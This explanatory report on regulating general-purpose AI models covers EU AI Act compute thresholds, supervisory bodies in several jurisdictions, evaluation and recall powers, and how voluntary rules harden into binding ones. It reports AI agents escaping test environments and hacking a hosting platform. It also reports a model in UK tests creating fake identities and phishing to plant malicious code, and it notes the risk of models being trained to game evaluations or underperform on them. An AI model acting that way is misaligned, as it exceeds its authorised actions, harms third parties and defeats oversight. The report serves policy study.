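# Regulatory powers over general-purpose AI models: supervisory design and the move from soft to hard rules

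## General-purpose models, soft rules and hard rules: the basic terms

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is an AI model that has been trained on a very large amount of data, can do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2023 governments began looking for ways to supervise the few companies that make the most capable models. They mostly started with pledges, voluntary codes, or laws whose penalties would take effect later. By December 2026 the European Union (EU) had a statute, the AI Act, that was enforceable by fines. The United States had an officially voluntary scheme, but a government order in June had led one company to take two models offline. The United Kingdom had a well-regarded testing institute with no power to compel anyone. Much of the dispute over these arrangements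 is about whether a framework that starts with voluntary codes or postponed duties can later move to orders, fines and the withdrawal of models.

### Models, products and the companies behind them

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is based mainly on what a model can do. A GPAI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, but the definition doesn't require this. In self-supervised training, the model learns by predicting held-back pieces of the data, such as the next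 word, so people need not label examples by hand. The definition applies whether the company sells access to the model or gives it away. The only exception is for models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

ChatGPT is an application that runs on an AI model. The provider of a GPAI model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that integrates the model into its own AI system is a downstream provider. If a software firm builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model, the firm is the downstream provider, and the law office that subscribes to the tool is a user. The AI Act also has an upper tier for the most capable GPAI models, called models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra safety duties.

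The distinction between model and product matters because products can inherit a model's flaws. A model's abilities and failings take shape while its maker trains it. A company that later builds on it adds instructions, an interface and perhaps some filters, but otherwise uses the model as it is. According to Schwab and colleagues, every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, and because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see those capabilities by examining a single application. Suppose a bank's help desk, a homework tutor and a programming assistant all run on the same model, and someone finds a prompt that gets it to explain how to make a poison. The prompt will probably work on all three. The bank can patch its help desk, but that won't protect the tutor. If the maker corrects the model, the correction can reach every product that uses the new version.

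That is the main reason some governments regulate the maker as well as the user. Events in 2026 added another reason by showing that a model can cause harm before it has any ordinary users. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, one of several episodes that year in which AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke out of test environments, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A law aimed only at finished products would hardly have covered such episodes.

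There is a serious case for concentrating on use instead. Schwab and colleagues set out to test the view of the analyst Anton Leicht, who holds that enforcement of the AI Act against the leading developers is politically fragile, and that states without such developers can achieve more by governing how people deploy models. Some harms also depend heavily on the setting. If a recruiter uses a model to rank applicants and the ranking is unfair, the model's maker may never hear of it. Schwab and colleagues answer that duties on development and duties on deployment cannot straightforwardly replace each other. This seems right, and the AI Act contains both. But it does not answer Leicht's political point, because a duty on the maker achieves little if no government is willing to enforce it.

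### Is there a duty, and can anyone enforce it?

Asking separately whether a company has a legal duty and whether anyone can enforce that duty is more useful than placing rules on a single scale from "soft" to "hard", as people often do.

A hard rule is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce with orders or penalties. The AI Act's rules for GPAI models have been hard rules in this sense since August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider must document certain information about its model, put in place a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can now act against those that do not comply. A soft rule is one that no authority can enforce as such, for example a voluntary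 code, a guideline or a pledge. The safety commitments that AI companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit were soft rules. A company that broke one might be embarrassed, but the commitment itself gave no regulator grounds for a fine.

The two answers can also differ. For one year, from 2 August 2025, providers of GPAI models in the EU had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The European Commission describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* how the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. On the strict definition, these duties were soft rules until August 2026, although a provider in breach was still breaking the law.

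The opposite mismatch arose in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Licensing here means a rule that no company may release, or train, a model without prior official approval. Companies complied anyway. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the laboratories "likely" thought resisting would harm them more than complying. This inference about their motives is hard to check while the White House keeps the framework secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further and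 describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, in which companies wait for official consent although no law requires it. The framework is still a soft rule in the sense used here, because the government cannot punish a refusal as a breach of it, though it has other powers that a company might reasonably fear.

Neither question depends much on how detailed a rule is. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation does and still carry no penalty, while a statute can create a duty but leave how it operates to rules that do not exist yet. A long, technical code may therefore look tougher than a short law but be much weaker.

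Soft rules are still the norm. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to GPAI models were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and the percentage counts trivial and major provisions equally. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative because it does not depend on how provisions are counted.

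### How a soft start can harden

Deferral means starting with soft rules and delaying binding duties or their enforcement. Some deferrals have an end set in law, and others are open-ended. Escalation may follow. The term covers two events, either of which can happen without the other. Escalation against a provider means taking stronger measures against one company under existing rules. Escalation of the rules means making the rules for all companies binding or stricter.

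Either kind of rule may depend on a trigger, a fact or finding that permits or requires a stronger step. The difference matters because a trigger that only permits action leaves the authority free to do nothing. That flexibility may be wise, or it may invite lobbying.

In practice there are five routes from soft to hard, and each runs into its own difficulty.

The most familiar form of the move from soft to hard rules is a series of increasingly strong steps against one provider. The AI Office prefers to start with informal dialogue. If that fails, it can send a request for information (a formal demand for documents or answers), ask for access to the model, require the provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. The difficult questions are what the authority must know before it moves from one measure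 to the next, and whether it will then do so.

A voluntary code can also give way to binding rules for everyone. In the EU, providers may sign and follow a code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. A provider that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show compliance some other way. The Commission published the code for GPAI models on 10 July 2025, according to the list in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Had the code failed, or had the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules, which bind every provider. This arrangement raises the questions of whether companies believe the Commission would issue such rules, and who should judge whether a code is adequate when the AI Office also helped to create it.

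Enforcement may instead begin on a date fixed in advance. No one has to find a company at fault first, and companies know what is coming, but the legislature can move the date. The EU did so in July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legal standards and some national authorities were late. The start date for enforcement against GPAI providers remained 2 August 2026.

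A government may simply promise to legislate later. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said "We will legislate wherever necessary". This commits the government to very little, because Narayan did not define "necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Both statements are in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A reader judging such a promise can look for a trigger or, failing that, a deadline, and for anything that would make it hard for the government to drop the matter.

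Finally, officials may use a power that the legislature created for another purpose, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the tool fits badly, because export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, and this order cut off all foreign nationals from whole models. Such a power already exists, which is a large advantage in an emergency. However, it is for the courts to decide whether the law extends that far, and other companies cannot tell in advance what conduct will lead officials to use the power against them.

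These routes can overlap. The same provider may face a fixed date, a code and a request for information within a few weeks, as happened in the EU in the summer of 2026.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven American AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary pledges on the safety of their models.
- 1 November 2023: The Federal Register published *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which President Biden directed federal agencies to act on AI safety and security. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
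- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.
- 2 August 2025: The Act's duties for providers of GPAI models began to apply, about three weeks after the code of practice appeared.
- June 2026: On 2 June President Trump signed the order on voluntary pre-release access. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.
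- August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents such providers.
- 18 November 2026: British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which they found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. They noted that its AI Security Institute, which tests models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.
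- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents, perhaps within the month. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

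## Who supervises, and which models are covered

National authorities cannot enforce the EU's rules for GPAI models, so only one body in the EU could open the proceedings that Bloomberg expects against OpenAI and Anthropic. Setting a supervisor's remit, the area within which it may act, means choosing which body will supervise, which companies or models it will cover, and which risks it may act on.

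The range of organisations a regulator supervises is fairly independent of the range of harms it covers. The British data protection regulator can approach almost any organisation in the country, but only about personal data. The AI Office deals with far fewer companies and a much wider range of harms. For the most advanced models these include systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the examples of a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people cannot properly control. California's law concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. China's rules put most weight on what a public chatbot tells its users. One model can therefore fall within several remits for different reasons.

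### Five designs for a supervisor

| Design | Who appoints it | What it may demand | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the executive (EU AI Office) | The European Commission | Documents, answers and access to models, with fines for refusal | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice reviews decisions |
| Testing institute (UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | The government department it belongs to | Nothing; companies agree to tests | The same department |
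| Existing office that receives filings (California, New York) | Governors choose the heads of the offices; voters elect the attorneys general who seek penalties | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | State government; courts decide on penalties |
| Sector regulators (UK) | Mostly ministers | Information and compliance from firms in their own field | Parliament; courts and tribunals hear appeals |
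| Filing before public release (Cyberspace Administration of China) | The party and state leadership | A security assessment and a filing before launch | The party and state leadership |

Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 88* page, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes this division of enforcement as a hybrid.

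Centralising this part makes sense because providers usually sell the same model throughout the EU, and 27 national authorities might reach different conclusions about it while competing to hire the same scarce specialists. The drawback is less independence. EU law forbids ministers to instruct a data protection authority, but the AI Office has no such protection from the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with Washington. A scientific panel of independent experts partly makes up for this. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, although the Commission can disagree.

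The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute, also tests models only by agreement with their makers. Testing by consent can still produce serious findings. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes the British institute's cyber tests of late July 2026, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the agent created fake identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on 4 August, but neither it nor CAISI has the power to order a developer to change a model.

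*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests keeping the institute as a source of expertise inside government, like the National Cyber Security Centre, and having it inform a separate, independent regulator for the leading AI companies. Companies may well show more to a tester that cannot fine them, but the regulator might have to gather the same evidence again under its own powers before it could act.

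California and New York rely on agencies set up for other purposes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which 2026 amendments brought close to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. The act's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such statutes.

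Voters elect the attorneys general, so these laws do not depend wholly on the governor's willingness to enforce them. The laws' weakness is that no office judges whether a safety framework is good enough. As ARI points out, no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has therefore largely complied.

Britain leaves most AI harms to the regulators of particular fields. Its competition, financial, communications and data protection regulators coordinate through a joint forum. According to Wright, in August 2026 the forum finished collecting evidence on how to verify that an AI agent has its user's authority to act. That month the Solicitors Regulation Authority reminded lawyers that they remain personally responsible for work they produce with AI. These regulators know their industries and already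 have powers over them, but they can regulate a model's developer only on matters within their own field, such as the use of personal data in training. It is unclear which of them would have handled the case of the agent that attacked an open-source project.

China checks services before the public can use them. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023 and still apply, a company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The filing works much like a licence, because the company cannot lawfully launch the service without completing it. However, a developer that does not offer its model to the mainland public does not have to file, so agents that escaped during a company's internal tests would have been outside the system.

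The US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members under the supervision of a government agency. American stockbrokers have long had one. Members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the federal courts, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or the body to stifle the industry. The article argues that every regulatory scheme faces these risks and that careful governance rules can limit them. The proposals so far contain little detail on such rules, so it is too early to tell whether they would work.

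### How a model enters the EU's remit

The lower tier of the EU's rules covers every GPAI model. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, typically takes about 10^23 of them. A narrow model above this threshold can still fall outside the rules, and a very general one below it can be covered.

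The upper level covers models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, these are models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros. Free, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties at the lower level, but they have no exemption at the upper level.

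Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 10,000 chips each do 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 5 × 10^18 in total. The run will therefore take six million seconds, or about 69 days. If training starts on 1 April, the model will cross the 10^25 threshold after two million seconds, on 24 April.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". If the company committed its chips to this run on 1 March, it knew then that the model would meet the threshold, and its notice is due by 15 March, before training has begun. This rule is sensible because a run that uses 10,000 chips for ten weeks has to be planned in advance.

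The count is cumulative and includes the compute used for pre-training (the first and usually largest phase), for later fine-tuning, and for generating synthetic training data. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) explains how to calculate it. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning reaches 1.1 × 10^25, which crosses the threshold even though neither phase would alone.

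With its notice, the company may argue that this model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It might show, for example, that the training run went badly and that the model trails far behind the leaders. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so making one does not delay them. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from 24 April. If it accepts the argument on 1 June, they end when the company hears of the decision.

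The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. It may consider factors such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this route to ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and concludes that the Commission could designate it. That is debatable, because a designated model must first be a GPAI model, and a protein model may lack "significant generality". Still, the example shows that a model could be dangerous in one field with a fraction of the threshold compute.

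It is unclear how willing the Commission is to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, based on an internal note, that the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Article 51 still had the 10^25 threshold on 27 July 2026.

### Modified models, and products from the model's own maker

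Many companies take another firm's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A firm that starts with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can use 6 × 10^24 on further training, a fifth of the original, and remain an ordinary downstream provider. If it uses 1.2 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a new model, although it need only document its own changes and new training data. Original providers often keep their compute totals secret. For such cases, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists fixed thresholds of a third of 10^23 FLOP for GPAI models in general and a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, for those with systemic risk.

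The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not sensibly perform, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the Commission acknowledges that safeguards are easier to remove once a provider has released a model openly. A firm that removed an open model's safety training would stay far below the one-third threshold, so the original provider would have to foresee the problem in its own risk assessment. The rule is only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice could disagree, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

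Models from outside the EU also fall within the remit. If a company builds an American or Chinese model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model's maker normally counts as the provider. If the maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company selling the product counts as the provider instead.

The other hard case is a product made by the model's own developer, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the product, so two supervisors could have examined effectively the same thing. The original Act already gave the AI Office some powers over such products. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 made those powers exclusive and extended them to companies in the same corporate group. Under the amended Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, the AI Office alone supervises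 an AI system if its maker, or a company in the maker's group, also developed the GPAI model it is built on. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

ChatGPT now qualifies on both grounds. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, above the legal threshold of 45 million, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

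National bodies supervise the exceptions, which include products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and finance. They also supervise independent users of a product. If a recruitment agency uses ChatGPT to rank applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the agency. If an independent software firm builds a legal research tool on Claude, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises Claude. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months.

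The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justify the change on grounds of coherence and the reach of these systems. That reasoning is strong for ChatGPT but weaker for agents that one company builds on another's model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents blur the division between national authorities and the AI Office and may delay intervention. If a travel firm's agent, running on a third party's model, starts making fraudulent bookings, the fault may lie in the model, in the software around it or in the firm's instructions. Different authorities are responsible for each, so someone has to find the cause before it is clear which authority should act.

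### Regulating by compute, by capability or by company

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. The threshold also limited the burden to a few developers, at least at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends it on the ground that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

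However, a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have reached it. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher, but there is no reliable recent count. Many of the compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, and in Epoch's checks such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure whether a model such as Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

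Most of the 33 models, including the original GPT-4 from 2023, are no longer among the most advanced. The AI Office also cannot yet enforce the rules against many of them because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. For now, the AI Office can therefore enforce the rules only against newer models, which are also the ones that matter most.

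One remedy is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for the leading systems doubles roughly every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. In mid-2025, only two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a figure, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, were above 10^26. The relief would not last long, however, because Epoch AI separately projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. The Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary but sets no formula or timetable, so companies cannot predict when it will change.

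President Biden's 2023 order, no longer in force, used the higher figure of 10^26 for its reporting duty. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that the Californian count includes retraining.

A more basic objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU threshold ignores inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. A developer can have a model reason at length, or try many answers and keep the best. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a simple design might need only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio probably varies a lot from task to task, but the general point is well supported. Prabhakar and colleagues recall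 that DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 how further training of an existing model could produce strong reasoning, and no DeepSeek model is among Epoch's 33.

In EU law, compute only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. But the automatic duty to notify does not cover such a model, so the Commission has to learn about it, evaluate it and be ready to defend its decision. Another problem is that the authorities rely on companies to report their own compute.

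A regulator's remit could be defined directly by capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does this, covering general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, so GPT-4 would have dropped out long ago without any official decision. It would also cover a model that is inexpensive to train but performs well. However, a developer learns the result only after training, too late for any duty that should apply during it. Somebody must also choose the benchmarks, and a developer with a reason to score low could do so deliberately. A company's legal position would also depend on its rivals, since a competitor's much better model could suddenly release it from its duties. The paper acknowledges that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending, which are easier to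 measure.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. The events of 2026 support their argument. The agents that escaped did so during testing, where the important factors are how a company secures its test environments, whom it alerts and whether its staff can stop a run. These company practices persist from one model to the next. Regulating companies also avoids disputes over when a modified model becomes a new one and whether the AI Act covers models that a company keeps in-house. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover such models.

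The obvious objection to regulating by size is that danger does not always come with it. A small laboratory with an efficient method could stay outside the law, while a large company with ordinary models would bear the full cost. Supporters can answer that few small laboratories have so far reached the frontier. That answer depends on frontier training staying expensive, and if it stopped being true, the change would be sudden.

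No single measure avoids these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, accepts that all thresholds are imperfect, because a threshold draws a sharp line and most risks vary continuously. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. The most promising compromise is probably to use compute and company size, which are easy to measure, to decide who must report to the supervisor, and capability tests to decide who has the heavier duties. The EU already has the elements of this approach, except that it does not consider company size. California uses compute and company size but not capability. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, so a company with a highly dangerous model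 and revenue of $400 million would not have to publish a safety framework.

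## What a supervisor can do: from information requests to recall

A supervisor needs powers as well as a remit to make a company act. The EU has specified its powers over GPAI providers more fully than anyone else, in Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using them. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission adopts an implementing regulation itself, after consulting a committee of national officials. Such a regulation binds companies as a statute does, but it may only work out the details of an existing statute, which matters for the most drastic of the powers described below.

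### Documents and answers

The mildest formal step is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. Providers of models with systemic risk should expect to show incident records, risk assessments and cybersecurity documents, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If an agent escaped from a test environment, the AI Office could ask for the incident record and for information that nobody had to write down at the time, such as which employees were able to stop the run.

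Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A provider can contest a request that doesn't meet these requirements. In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained the request's purpose too vaguely. A provider may reply through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible for any mistakes they make.

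Article 91 provides for only one kind of information request, and the model provider must answer it. The rule is different for AI systems, the finished products built on models. The official text of the EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 lets the AI Office either send the maker of a system a "simple request", which the maker may decline to answer, or adopt a decision that compels an answer. The first requests to GPAI providers, in August 2026, were confusingly titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports. A provider that ignored one because of its title would run a considerable risk.

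### Testing the model

The AI Office learns from documents what a company believes, or wants others to believe, about its model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may also evaluate the model, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this and may demand access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send text to a model and receive its replies.

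With API access, evaluators can find out whether a model will explain how to make a poison when someone asks in the ordinary way, but they learn much less about what the model could do if someone removed its safety training. To test that, they need the model's weights, the numbers set during training. To judge whether a thief could copy those weights, they need to see the computers that host them.

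Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with the model. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording allows for more. Its decision must specify the access and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider cannot meet the request with a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

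The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that can read the evaluators' prompts can learn what they are looking for and train the model to pass those particular tests. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so the weights of a leading model would be easier to steal while outsiders are handling them with some of the logs off.

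Companies raised similar objections to the Commission's draft of March 2026. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, called for better protection of models' integrity and security, stronger rights of defence and more legal certainty in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that a Dutch business association, AI & Partners, objected to staff-level access because the standard would vary by provider. A company that lets many engineers handle the weights would have to grant more access than one with tight controls. The association instead proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

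The final text keeps staff-level access, though that access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission softened the rule on logs. The draft would have let it demand that providers "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final text lets it demand only that they "disable" them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the draft as a way to help the EU scrutinise models. The Commission seems to have the better case on depth of access, since evaluators who see only what customers see depend on the provider for all other information. The worry about theft is harder to dismiss. Experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must examine before appointing them, but the regulation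 sets no specific technical standard for those protocols.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent enough to evaluate a model, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission itself, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes a candidate. Excluding them automatically would probably leave few people to choose from. Few people are qualified to do evaluations, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and many of them gained their experience by working for the developers. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment because of the objection only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

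It is less clear whether the Commission may test a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can, but Article 92 does not mention release. The argument for the power is strongest for models with systemic risk. Their providers' duties begin when training crosses the compute threshold, so it would be odd if nobody could check compliance until release. A provider could reply that the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models still in development.

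### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers the heavier measures. The European Commission may request a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it, which might include stronger filters or ending the model's access to a tool. It may also request the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

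This list has an odd gap. The provision on requesting compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as protecting the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. If a provider failed to report an incident, the Commission could fine it, but to request a remedy it would have to evaluate the model first or use the much heavier power to restrict it. The omission may be a drafting mistake.

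The words "withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law. Withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back or disabling what customers already have. Both are easy for a model that runs on its provider's own servers. The provider can close the service to new customers or to everyone, and closing it to everyone cuts off every product built on the model at once. If the provider has published the weights, it can take down its own download page, but it cannot retrieve the copies that people have already made, so a recall would be close to meaningless.

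On 11 September 2026, after the agent escapes, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This slightly overstates its power. Under the provisions reprinted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Commission requests that a model's provider act and can fine it for refusing. By contrast, if the operator of a risky AI system does not correct it in time, the national authority must itself take measures to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an authority responsible for a system may go as far as asking other companies to cut off the API through which people reach it. Article 93 gives the Commission no comparable power when a model provider refuses to act.

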